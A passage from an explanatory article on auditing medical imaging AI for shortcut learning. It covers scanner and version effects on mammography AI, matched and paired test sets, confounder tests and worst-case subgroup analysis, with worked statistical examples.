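Kelly and colleagues suggest three causes: newer machines, human readers whose specificity had risen since 2016, and a different case mix. The live data can't separate them, but the stored images offer some evidence about the machines. The system recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on a Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, and 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. Performance was otherwise much the same across Hologic, GE and Siemens machines.

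Kheiron had also calibrated Mia on the Lorad Selenia before the Aberdeen test. Two products from different companies therefore had problems on the same newer machine. The cause is more likely to be some property of that machine's images than an oddity in one company's training data, although both companies may have trained their products mainly on images from older equipment.

Evidence on sensitivity also built up slowly in the live phase. Both services together found only 73 cancers, and recall rates varied considerably from week to week. Kelly and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs 150 to 200 cancers found by screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure sensitivity in one subgroup to within 5 percentage points. That number of examinations may be too low, because at the study's own rate of about 8 such cancers per 1,000 women, it would take 19,000 to 25,000. Few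 hospitals could collect that many for each machine and software version, so hospitals will mostly have to rely on recall rates and scores.

### A test on four manufacturers' machines

Not every change of equipment causes trouble. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, tested Mia 2.0 on 275,900 cases from three centres in England and one in Hungary. Kheiron employees co-wrote this study too, but an outside research company carried out the main statistical analysis. The thresholds came from earlier data on other patients. The figures for Mia on its own were:

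| Centre | Manufacturer | Mia's sensitivity | Mia's specificity | First human reader's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Hologic | 79.9% | 89.2% | 95.0% |
| Nottingham | GE | 76.9% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| Lincolnshire | Siemens | 77.3% | 89.9% | 96.4% |
| MaMMa Klinika, Hungary | IMS Giotto | 85.7% | 96.1% | 95.4% |

The English results varied little between centres. The team also simulated double reading with Mia as the second reader, and at every centre the results were at least as good as those of two human readers, within a margin of 10%.

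Mia's specificity with its preset threshold was 89.2% in Leeds and 52.7% in Aberdeen, although both sites used Hologic machines and the same product line. A vendor could truthfully tell a buyer it had tested the product on Hologic machines, and the buyer could still recall half of its patients. The buyer therefore also has to ask for the machine's model and the software version.

Each centre contributed images from only one manufacturer, so the similar figures don't prove that the manufacturer has no effect. If Mia performed worse on Siemens images but Lincolnshire's patients were easier to classify, the two effects could cancel out. The same problem applies to Mia's higher specificity in Hungary, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to regional differences. The human readers had about the same specificity in Hungary as in England, so easier patients are not an obvious explanation. The cause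 could be the Giotto machines or something else about the Hungarian programme, which invites younger women and screens them every two years instead of every three. Data from a centre that assigned patients more or less at random to machines from two manufacturers would show the manufacturer's effect more clearly.

### When the vendor updates the product

The AI product also changes over time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, another commercial mammography product, on the same 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. Because both versions scored the same images, any difference in the scores must come from the product. According to the vendor, version 2.1 has a different architecture from version 1.7 and was trained on images from more manufacturers' machines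 and more centres.

The newer version was better overall, with an AUC of 0.976 for cancers found at screening, compared with 0.949 for the older one. Transpara grades each examination from 1 to 10, and the share of these cancers with the top grade rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. But 11 of the 737 cancers lost the top grade after the update, and in three of those cases both radiologists had considered the images at least moderately suspicious.

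Totals can stay almost the same even when many individual scores change. Of 200 cancers found between screening rounds, 23 gained the top grade under the new version and 24 lost it, so the number with that grade fell only from 90 to 89. A hospital should compare the scores case by case before and after an update, because comparing only totals would miss these changes.

Larsen and colleagues did not test for proxy features, and all their images came from one model of Siemens machine. Still, a version trained on data from different hospitals and machines may have picked up different proxies, so an audit of version 1.7 may not hold for version 2.1. A hospital that updates the product and the scanner software in the same month also loses the clear comparison that Aberdeen had. It can partly recover that comparison by running a fixed set of stored images through both product versions, which isolates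 the effect of the product update.

### How an external test can mislead

Results from an outside hospital don't reliably show whether a model uses a shortcut, though many buyers treat them as the decisive test. Performance can fall there for other reasons, and it can hold even when the model does use a shortcut.

A fall in performance may come from case mix, as when a hospital sees more of the subtle fractures that the hip fracture model missed more often. Comparing the model with human readers controls for this imperfectly, because case mix may affect them differently. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the first human reader recalled 11.8% of women at their first screen and about 4.5% of those who had attended before (calculated from the totals). Google's system recalled 7.1% and about 6.4%. Human readers can compare a returning woman's images with her earlier ones, while Google's system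 looks only at the current images. If the share of first screens at a service rose from 14% to 30%, the human recall rate would rise by more than a percentage point and the AI's by about a tenth of a point. An auditor who judged the AI against the human rate might wrongly conclude that the AI had improved.

The way a hospital counts cancers can greatly change a system's measured sensitivity. With the same images and software, Google's system had a sensitivity of 0.541 when the team counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, and 0.913 when it counted only those that screening had found. Two hospitals that follow their patients for different lengths of time could therefore report very different results for a product that works equally well at both. Auditors can remove this problem by using the same definitions at every site, but they need to compare matched patients to account for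 differences in case mix.

A good result can also mislead if the proxy is present at both hospitals. A well-known demonstration dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups published models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) trained networks in the same way and tested them on outside data.

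The study used two datasets. In the first, the COVID-19 images were 408 X-rays taken largely from scientific publications, and the images without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital. Every difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, as the machine did in the photoacoustic experiment when φ was 1. The second dataset was meant to be fairer because both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the images without COVID-19 still came from one hospital, and those with it came from several hospitals and a later period.

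The team trained a network on each dataset and tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on images from the other. The networks did well on their own dataset, but those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance on the second. For example, a model with an AUC of 0.98 would drop to 0.74 if it lost half of its margin over chance. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on outside data, so drawing all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

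DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the fall in performance. Simpler networks did no better on outside data. The images from publications might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the team counted only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

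The external test could not expose every proxy feature. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original one, and the differences in patient positioning that the models used were present in both datasets. If such a feature is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that relies on it will pass the test. The team concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected signs of the disease, because half of it had disappeared on the external data and some of the rest probably came from features like these.

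DeGrave and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues as a forerunner of their work. That study found that a model can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays.

An external test can expose a proxy only if the proxy relates to the disease differently at the new hospital. For example, a model that recognises only whether a scan came from a portable machine would do equally well at any hospital that uses portable machines in the same way.

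## Matching patients and testing for dependence on the scanner

A hospital can use its own cases to detect a model that relies on the type of X-ray machine, by comparing diseased and healthy patients imaged on the same type. Suppose it has 500 X-rays from portable machines, of which 200 show the disease, and 500 from fixed units, of which 50 do. A model that uses only the machine type flags every portable image as diseased. It correctly flags 200 of the 250 diseased cases, a sensitivity of 0.80, and wrongly flags 300 of the 750 healthy ones, a false-positive rate of 0.40. Its AUC is (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70. Within each machine type, however, every image gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.50.

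The AUC compares every diseased case with every healthy one, and here more than half of those pairs come from different machines:

| Diseased case from | Healthy case from | Share of pairs | Machine-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Fixed | 48% | Always ranks the pair correctly |
| Portable | Portable | 32% | Tie |
| Fixed | Fixed | 12% | Tie |
| Fixed | Portable | 8% | Always ranks the pair wrongly |

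With ties counted as half, that gives 0.48 + 0.44 · 0.5 = 0.70. A real product is more likely to combine the type of machine with signs of disease. If it had an AUC of 0.75 on each type of machine but scored every portable image above every fixed-unit one, its overall AUC would be 0.48 + 0.44 · 0.75 = 0.81. A buyer relying on the overall AUC would overestimate how well the product separates patients imaged on the same type of machine.

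Splitting the data by traits such as machine type works well for one or two traits, but ten yes/no traits would produce 1,024 groups, most of them nearly empty. With that many traits, a *matched test set* is more practical. Its diseased and healthy cases are alike in the chosen traits, so those traits cannot separate them. In the example, 80% of the diseased cases come from portable machines, so the hospital keeps all 250 diseased cases and draws 200 healthy cases from portable machines and 50 from fixed units. The machine-only model's sensitivity and false-positive rate are now both 0.80, so its AUC is 0.50.

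Both approaches need only the product's outputs, the true diagnoses and a record of the trait, but they leave fewer cases to analyze. The matched set leaves out 500 of the 750 healthy X-rays. Chance alone can move the AUC of a worthless score by about 0.05 in either direction in a set of that size, and by about 0.08 among the fixed-unit images, which include only 50 diseased cases.

### Hip fractures in New York

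In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues applied matching to a model they had trained themselves. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Software labeled about 3% of the images as fractures, based on the radiologists' notes. They also had data on five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 "hospital process" variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

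All 19 of these could be predicted from the X-ray better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for the priority mark, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. To find out whether the fracture model depended on such information, the team kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and paired each with the most similar remaining image without a fracture. They repeated this with more and more traits:

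| Basis for choosing the healthy cases | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

The interval around the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. An auditor who had matched only on age and sex, as many studies do, would have found almost nothing wrong. The drop to 0.67 may be partly due to the scanners, because matching on all five patient traits happened to make the odds of a fracture similar on the two most common ones.

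Matched cases can be harder to read, but age probably doesn't explain the result, because matching on age and sex raised the sample's average age from 67 to 75 and barely changed the AUC.

The model's design made it especially prone to this problem. The team used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and passed only ten summary values to the final classifier. Only 572 training images showed a fracture. The scanner's model was the best predictor of eight of the ten summary values. The result shows that an AI model with a respectable AUC can depend almost entirely on variables like this one, but it is weak evidence of how often commercial products do.

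Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on the Australian hip fracture model discussed earlier. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. The model crops each image to the hip joint, which removes the edges, where labels and other markings often appear. It keeps the cropped image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which preserves fine detail. This test was easier to pass, however, because the Australian data had fewer traits to match on.

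A model that relies on patient traits can do harm even if those traits predict fractures. A doctor already knows the patient's age and whether she fell, and may treat the model's score as separate evidence. In a simulation, combining the score with patient traits as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model trained on both together reached 0.86. The loss is small, but the doctor can't tell how much of the score reflects information already in the notes.

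### Chest drains

Some traits aren't in any database, so somebody has to look for them in the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found their model's problem with chest drains when a radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible in each test image. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The 0.77 is the relevant figure for a tool meant to find untreated patients. Of the model's positive calls, 90% were right in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

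If all three AUCs had been calculated with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or about 0.91, since 80% of the cases had a drain. The reported overall AUC doesn't quite match this, so the healthy images may have differed. An auditor should state which healthy cases are compared with each group and, if possible, include patients who have a drain but no remaining pneumothorax. Without such patients, a higher AUC for cases with drains could also mean that their pneumothoraces were easier to see.

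Matching can also explain a gap between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference between men and women in pneumothorax detection on a public dataset in which drains were more common in one sex than the other. After the drains were balanced, the difference was no longer significant. The paper attributes a large part of the gap to the drains, which is plausible, although a non-significant difference can still be real. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) guards against this kind of imbalance by sampling the same combinations of findings and labels for every demographic group.

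Labelling drains takes a radiologist's time, but the test set only has to be labelled once. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2023) provides drain labels for some public pneumothorax images.

### COVID-19 in voice recordings

During the pandemic, many groups tried to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues counted 93 papers reporting evidence that this could work, 44 of them with performance above 0.90 (*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, 2022). The team then collected recordings from 67,842 people in England with a laboratory test result, 23,514 of them positive. Each person read out a sentence, breathed out sharply and coughed.

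On a random split of the data, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. A second test set matched 907 infected people with 907 uninfected people. Matched people had the same sex, ten-year age band, recruitment route and answers on six items, including cough, sore throat and asthma. On this set the AUC was 0.619, with an interval of 0.594 to 0.644. The two figures come from models trained on different parts of the data, but that probably matters little, since a model trained on matched people reached only 0.635.

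How people joined the study explains much of the fall. Many volunteers had taken a test because they felt ill, while others came from a random survey of the population. Symptoms and infection therefore correlated at 0.66 in the study, compared with about 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. A model that detected symptoms from audio would do very well on these volunteers and much worse on the public.

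Cough is a real sign of COVID-19, and whether to match on it depends on the product's purpose, as with the chest drains. People can report a cough in a questionnaire, so an audio test is useful only if it adds something to their answers. Coppock and colleagues checked this with a test set that imitated the general population. When 20% of the uninfected people had symptoms, a simple model using symptoms and demographic data had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio model and 0.787 for the two combined. If the product was meant to replace the questionnaire, however, matching on symptoms would remove part of what it should detect.

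The remaining AUC of 0.619 could come from a sound specific to COVID-19 or from something the study didn't record, such as background noise. Using a simpler model, the team replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. This should have removed any sound unique to the infection, but the AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. This suggests an unrecorded difference between the groups, though the team calls the evidence inconclusive.

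### Tumour grade and linked biomarkers

The trait to control for can also be biological. Some models predict a tumour's molecular markers from microscope images, so that patients might not need a separate laboratory test. A study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* evaluated such models on more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. The University of Warwick's March 2026 press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes the results.

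Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a tendency to accumulate certain DNA errors. A model can therefore predict the mutation by recognising MSI. According to the release, accuracy fell substantially when the team looked only at MSI-positive tumours or only at high-grade breast cancers. The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts* reports that the team used both this kind of testing within subgroups and permutation tests, which shuffle the data to show what chance would produce.

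The release doesn't include the size of the fall, which makes it hard to judge how much real information about the markers remained. A hospital that repeats the analysis should compare AUCs within each group rather than plain accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how common the marker is in the group. A model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate in a group where 10% of tumours carry the marker, but only 50% accurate where half of them do.

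The release also reports that tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, predicted markers with about 75% accuracy, compared with just over 80% for the AI systems. In New York, the hospital process variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve the result. A hospital can build a similar baseline from its own records. A product that barely beats this baseline adds little, whatever it relies on. But a baseline that scores about as well as the product doesn't prove that the product uses the same information, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

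### The partial confounder test

An auditor can also test the relation between score and scanner directly. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, proposes the *partial confounder test*, where a confounder is a recorded trait that may be driving the predictions. Its null hypothesis is

H₀: ŷ ⟂ c | y

where ŷ is the model's score, c the scanner and y the true label. It means that among patients with the same label, the score is unrelated to the scanner. The condition on the label is essential. If portable machines image more diseased patients, any good model will give their images higher scores on average.

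The test has five steps:

1. Collect the score, label and scanner for every case.
2. Estimate how likely each scanner is for each label. In the X-ray example, a diseased case has a probability of 0.8 of coming from a portable machine and a healthy one 0.4.
3. Shuffle the scanner names among the cases many times, favouring arrangements that fit these probabilities.
4. Calculate R², the share of the variation in scores that the scanner explains, for the real data and for each shuffle.
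5. Take the share of shuffles with an R² at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value, and a small one counts against the null hypothesis.

If the label is yes/no, an auditor can get nearly the same result by shuffling the scanner names within the diseased cases and, separately, within the healthy cases.

The test assumes that the probabilities in step 2 are right. This assumption is easy to satisfy with two labels and a few scanners, but harder when c is a number such as the radiation dose. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, so the auditor should use one image per patient. It makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, which is useful because a product's scores often cluster near 0 and 1.

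In Spisak's simulations, when a trait explained about 4% of the variation in scores, the test detected it at least 94% of the time with 1,000 cases but only 17% to 54% of the time with 100. A hospital with a small test set therefore shouldn't take a non-significant result as reassurance. With many thousands of cases, even a trivial dependence will be statistically significant, so the auditor should also report how far the average scores and false-alarm rates differ between scanners.

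A companion test, the *full confounder test*, reverses the roles. Its null hypothesis, ŷ ⟂ y | c, is that the score says nothing about the disease once the scanner is known. The two tests together distinguish three simple cases:

| What the model reads | Score related to scanner, given the label | Score related to the label, given the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | Yes | No |
| Disease only | No | Yes |
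| Both | Yes | Yes |

Spisak tried the tests on a model that predicts autism from brain scans, using data from many imaging centres. The centre explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnoses but 16.9% of the variation in the model's predictions, and the partial test rejected its null hypothesis (p < 0.0001). Two standard methods for removing differences between centres reduced the predictions' dependence on the centre, but the test still detected it.

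One attempt to remove the effect of head movement on predictions strengthened it. Movement explained 11% of the variation in predictions before the correction and 36% after it, in the opposite direction. The full test then found no clear evidence that the predictions contained any information about autism beyond movement. A hospital should therefore repeat the tests after a vendor claims to have corrected a dependence.

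### Why a sound model can fail the test

Spisak describes the partial test's null hypothesis as the claim that the confounder doesn't directly drive the model. Rejecting it does not establish that the confounder directly drives the model, because a yes/no label leaves out how sick the patients are.

Suppose a model reads only the lungs and scores mild disease 0.6 and severe disease 0.9. Of the 200 diseased patients on portable machines, 150 have severe disease, compared with 10 of the 50 on fixed machines. The average score among diseased patients is then 0.825 on portable machines and 0.66 on fixed ones. The score depends on the machine given the label, and the test would easily detect this. But the model doesn't rely on the machine, because it would give each patient the same score on either one.

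Patients without the disease can differ in the same way. Someone too ill to leave bed may have fluid in the lungs or scars from an earlier infection, which a sound model could mistake for the disease.

If a radiologist grades the severity of each case, the auditor can repeat the test with the grade in place of the yes/no label. In the example, the difference would vanish. In practice, some of it may remain because the grades are coarse or the radiologist misjudges some cases. Only scanning the same patient on both machines avoids the problem altogether.

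The test can also miss a real dependence on the scanner. If a model raises the scores of portable images but the patients on portable machines have milder disease, the two effects can cancel out. A finding of no difference is therefore most convincing when the sample is large and the auditor knows that the patients on the two machines are similar.

### The worst-case subgroup

Dependence on the scanner matters most if the model would make many more errors on a different mix of patients and machines. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a way to estimate how much worse the model could perform, designed for an outside reviewer who has a finished model and a single test dataset.

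The auditor divides the recorded variables into those whose distribution should stay fixed, Z, and those that may change, W. For a hospital worried about machines, Z could be the diagnosis and age, and W the machine type. The auditor also chooses a share s of the cases. The method looks for the subgroup of that size with the highest average loss, where the loss can simply be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct call:

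Worst-case loss = max over h of (1/s) · E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)], with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s

Here μ(W, Z) is the expected loss for cases with given values of W and Z, and h is the proportion of those cases included in the subgroup. The condition on the right gives the subgroup the same distribution of Z as the full dataset, so the method can't just pick the oldest patients.

The machine-only model from the X-ray example has an accuracy of 0.65 because it gets 300 healthy portable cases and 50 diseased fixed-unit cases wrong. If Z is the diagnosis, W is the machine and s is one half, the subgroup must contain 125 diseased and 375 healthy cases. The worst choice includes all 350 errors, so the accuracy falls to 0.30. If s is one fifth, the subgroup must contain 50 diseased and 150 healthy cases, and in the worst choice the model gets them all wrong.

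With more variables, the auditor has to estimate μ. The method splits the data into several parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others to predict the loss from W and Z. It then estimates a cutoff for each value of Z and selects the cases in the remaining part whose predicted loss exceeds the cutoff. Finally, it averages the losses, correcting for errors in the predictions, and calculates a confidence interval. When the variables in W are all categorical, it adds a little random noise to break ties.

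This is an estimate and has no null hypothesis. But if errors were unrelated to W once Z is known, the worst subgroup would do no worse than the full dataset, so a gap between them can indicate that errors depend on W even after accounting for Z. A hospital can also set a minimum performance in advance and check whether the interval stays above it.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using an evaluation set of 10,000 emergency patients. They let the ordering of a laboratory test vary while keeping demographics and sepsis status fixed. Hospital A ordered the test for 11% of its patients overall, but for 23% of the patients in the 39% of cases where the model performed worst. Hospital B also ordered the test for 23% of its patients, and the model's actual accuracy there roughly matched the accuracy estimated for the Hospital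 A subgroup. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two hospitals in one network with similar patients.

In the worst subgroups, test orders were only weakly related to sepsis, so the model would do worse at hospitals where doctors test widely than at those where they test only patients they suspect of having it. Accuracy fell modestly even with twice as many orders, but only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never reported it would be right 97.9% of the time. A hospital should therefore choose a loss function that gives more weight to missed cases.

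The estimates are reliable only if the method predicts losses well enough, and very small subgroups need a lot of data. The method also cannot cover conditions missing from the dataset, such as a scanner the hospital has not yet bought. The result can be interpreted as the effect of a policy change, such as imaging more patients at the bedside, only if Z also includes everything that influences both the choice of machine and the outcome. If Z omits illness severity, the worst subgroup may simply contain the sickest patients.

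### Unrecorded traits and harder cases

Like G-AUDIT, all these methods can only account for recorded traits. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting data by recorded categories misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical logs don't record. In Aberdeen, for example, matching on the scanner model alone would have missed the software upgrade.

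Recorded traits also overlap, so matching on one at a time can attribute errors to the wrong one. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for several traits together in a study of mammography. Distortions in breast tissue structure raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the analysis adjusted for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant link with missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms.

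Matching can also lower the AUC of a model that ignores the machine, because the matched set may contain harder cases. Suppose such a model ranks a patient with the disease above one with clear lungs 95% of the time, but above one with a different lung illness only 75% of the time. Among patients without the disease, suppose 60% of those scanned on portable machines and 10% of those scanned on fixed units have a different lung illness. Patients with these other illnesses then make up 30% of the disease-free group in the full X-ray example, but 50% in the matched set, which draws most of its disease-free patients from portable machines. As a result, the AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.85.

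This drop is much smaller than the machine-only model's, from 0.70 to 0.50, but a real product's drop could be anywhere between the two. To interpret a drop like this, the hospital can have radiologists read the full and matched sets without knowing the diagnoses. If their performance falls by a similar amount, the matched cases are probably harder. If only the product gets worse, dependence on the matched traits is the more likely explanation, provided the radiologists weren't themselves guessing from the look of a portable X-ray.

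## Recording the same patient or specimen under two conditions

A matched test set makes diseased and healthy patients alike only in recorded traits. A *paired test* avoids this limit by comparing the model's outputs on two versions of the same case that differ in one feature. The simplest pairs are physical: a hospital records a patient or specimen twice, or processes one recording in two ways.

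When an auditor compares average scores from two scanners, the difference has two parts:

Mean score on B − mean score on A = effect of the scanner + effect of different patients

A model's outputs may differ between two scanners because of the scanners themselves or because of differences between the people scanned. If each scanner recorded different people, the auditor can measure only the combined effect. Recording the same people on both scanners removes the effect of differences between people, including differences in traits that nobody wrote down.

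This method works only if nothing else changes between the two recordings. A week's delay gives the disease time to progress, and a second radiographer may position the patient differently. A second X-ray also exposes the patient to radiation for no medical benefit. The most practical pairs therefore come from recordings that are harmless to repeat, such as skin photographs or scans of tissue slides, or from processing the same raw scanner data twice.

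### Surgical ink on moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they cut it out. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The vendor had trained the classifier on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified pictures of the skin).

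The test used 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The abstract describes imaging the same lesions one after the other, with and without the ink. The team then removed the markings by cropping the images by hand to the lesion itself. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Images | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
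| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the share of moles wrongly flagged by 38 percentage points. Since the moles were the same with and without the ink, case mix can't explain the rise. The AUC fell by less than 0.05, so a buyer who looked only at the AUC would have thought the ink fairly harmless.

The model raised 3 false alarms on the cropped images and 17 on the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. Removing the surrounding skin or making the lesion larger in the frame may also have mattered. An auditor who compared marked images with cropped ones would therefore attribute 55 extra false alarms to the ink instead of 41.

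Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink markings may have been more common on melanomas than on moles in the training data. That would make the ink a proxy feature, but their test did not measure how many training images had ink.

### Later tests of the same product line

Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, list the ink study among the tests of Moleanalyzer-Pro, which is made by the German company FotoFinder. Later results for the product vary widely. In a test on 100 cases, summarised in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, it had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 68.8%, compared with 77.1% and 69.5% for dermatologists who saw only the dermoscopic images. In a test on six sets of images, described in the review *Artificial Intelligence in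 Dermatology Image Analysis*, it did well except on melanomas of the mucous membranes and under the nails.

The product did much worse in Australia. Miller and colleagues tested it on 373 lesions from two Queensland clinics, 114 of them melanomas. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, it flagged 72 of the melanomas (63.2% sensitivity) and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (53.7% specificity). The AUC was about 0.61 at both clinics. In the European and American studies they cite, the product's sensitivity ranged from 81.6% to 97.1% and its specificity from 78.8% to 88.9%.

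The team suspects that the training images don't suit Australian patients. Case mix is at least as plausible an explanation. Every lesion in the study had already looked suspicious enough for an experienced doctor to remove it, so the moles that are easy to classify were missing. The melanomas were also at an early stage. Of the 114, 85 had not grown beyond the outer layer of the skin, and none was thicker than 1 millimetre. A comparison between countries can't separate these explanations, a problem that paired recordings avoid.

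None of these later tests compared marked with unmarked skin, so they don't show whether ink still affects newer versions. A clinic could find out by photographing each mole just before and just after marking it for removal. An auditor can also add some marks, such as scale bars, digitally, though editing an image creates other problems.

### Counting the cases that change

Suppose a hospital runs 200 healthy cases through a product, each with and without an artefact:

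| | Positive with artefact | Negative with artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Positive without artefact | 18 | 2 |
| Negative without artefact | 12 | 168 |

The artefact turned 12 cases positive and 2 negative. False alarms rose from 20 to 30, a net increase of 5 percentage points. *McNemar's exact test* checks whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 186 cases whose result stayed the same, since they say nothing about the direction of the change. If the artefact had no systematic effect, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like 14 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is

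p = 2 · (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 212 / 16,384 ≈ 0.013

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two changes in the rarer direction. The factor of 2 covers the opposite result, in which most cases turn negative.

If the hospital had found the same false-alarm rates, 10% and 15%, in two separate groups of 200 patients, the usual test for two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.13. Pairing makes the same difference much easier to detect. Even with pairing, the size of the effect is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

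The ink study is far clearer. The product wrongly flagged only 17 unmarked moles, so at most 17 could have changed from positive to negative. Even if all 17 did, 58 would have changed from negative to positive, and the p-value would still be below 0.0001.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 20 of 200 cases turned positive and 20 turned negative, the p-value would be 1, although the artefact had altered a fifth of all results. The auditor should therefore report both counts, along with the spread of the score differences if the product shows scores. Recording some cases twice under identical conditions also helps, because it shows how often results change anyway. If 40 of 200 results change between two scans on the same machine, 40 changes on a second machine are no more than rescanning alone would produce.

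Auditors should run the test separately on diseased cases, because an artefact that causes false alarms may also make the model detect some cases it would otherwise miss. Pooling diseased and disease-free cases would obscure both effects.

### One CT scan, two filters

A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a computer reconstructs images from these raw data. A filter called a *reconstruction kernel* determines how sharp the images look. A sharp kernel shows finer edges but also more noise. A hospital can reconstruct one scan with two kernels without exposing the patient to more radiation, as long as it does so before the scanner deletes the raw data.

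*Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 300 lung screening scans from Tianjin, China. The study tested AVIEW LCS, a commercial product from Coreline Soft, which employs some of the paper's authors. For each scan, the software had to decide whether there was a nodule that should guide follow-up, meaning one with a solid part of at least 30 cubic millimetres and no calcification. Two radiologists agreed that 111 people had such a nodule.

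| | Medium-soft kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Scans correctly flagged, of 111 | 86 (77.5%) | 35 (31.5%) |
| Scans correctly cleared, of 189 | 165 (87.3%) | 172 (91.0%) |
| Radiologists' chosen nodule detected, of 111 | 97 (87.4%) | 91 (82.0%) |

With the sharp kernel, the software still detected most of the nodules but classified many as calcified nodules, which are usually harmless. This misclassification accounts for 58 of the 76 scans it missed. The fall in sensitivity was significant (McNemar's test, p < 0.0001), but the difference in detection was not.

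The radiologists had judged nodule type on images from the medium-soft kernel, which may favour the software's results with that kernel. But the output changed between the paired images, whichever kernel was better for judging nodule type. Slice thickness mattered much less. Sensitivity fell only from 77.5% to 74.8% when the team converted the medium-soft images from 1-millimetre to 2-millimetre slices.

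At the 2-millimetre thickness, the software flagged 83 of the 111 scans with a soft kernel and the same number with the medium-soft one. But it agreed with the radiologists on nodule type less often with the soft kernel (32 of 53 nodules) than with the medium-soft one (43 of 55), a difference that the scan totals do not show.

An auditor can make many versions of each scan. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques in mitigating differences* describes a dataset of 100 chest scans, each reconstructed with three kernels at three radiation doses, which gives nine versions of each scan. Only the original dose was recorded. The researchers simulated the other two, a quarter and a tenth of the original, by adding noise to the raw data.

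### One raw mammogram, two processing versions

Processing each woman's raw mammogram with two versions of the machine's software would show how an upgrade like the one in Aberdeen affects an AI product's output.

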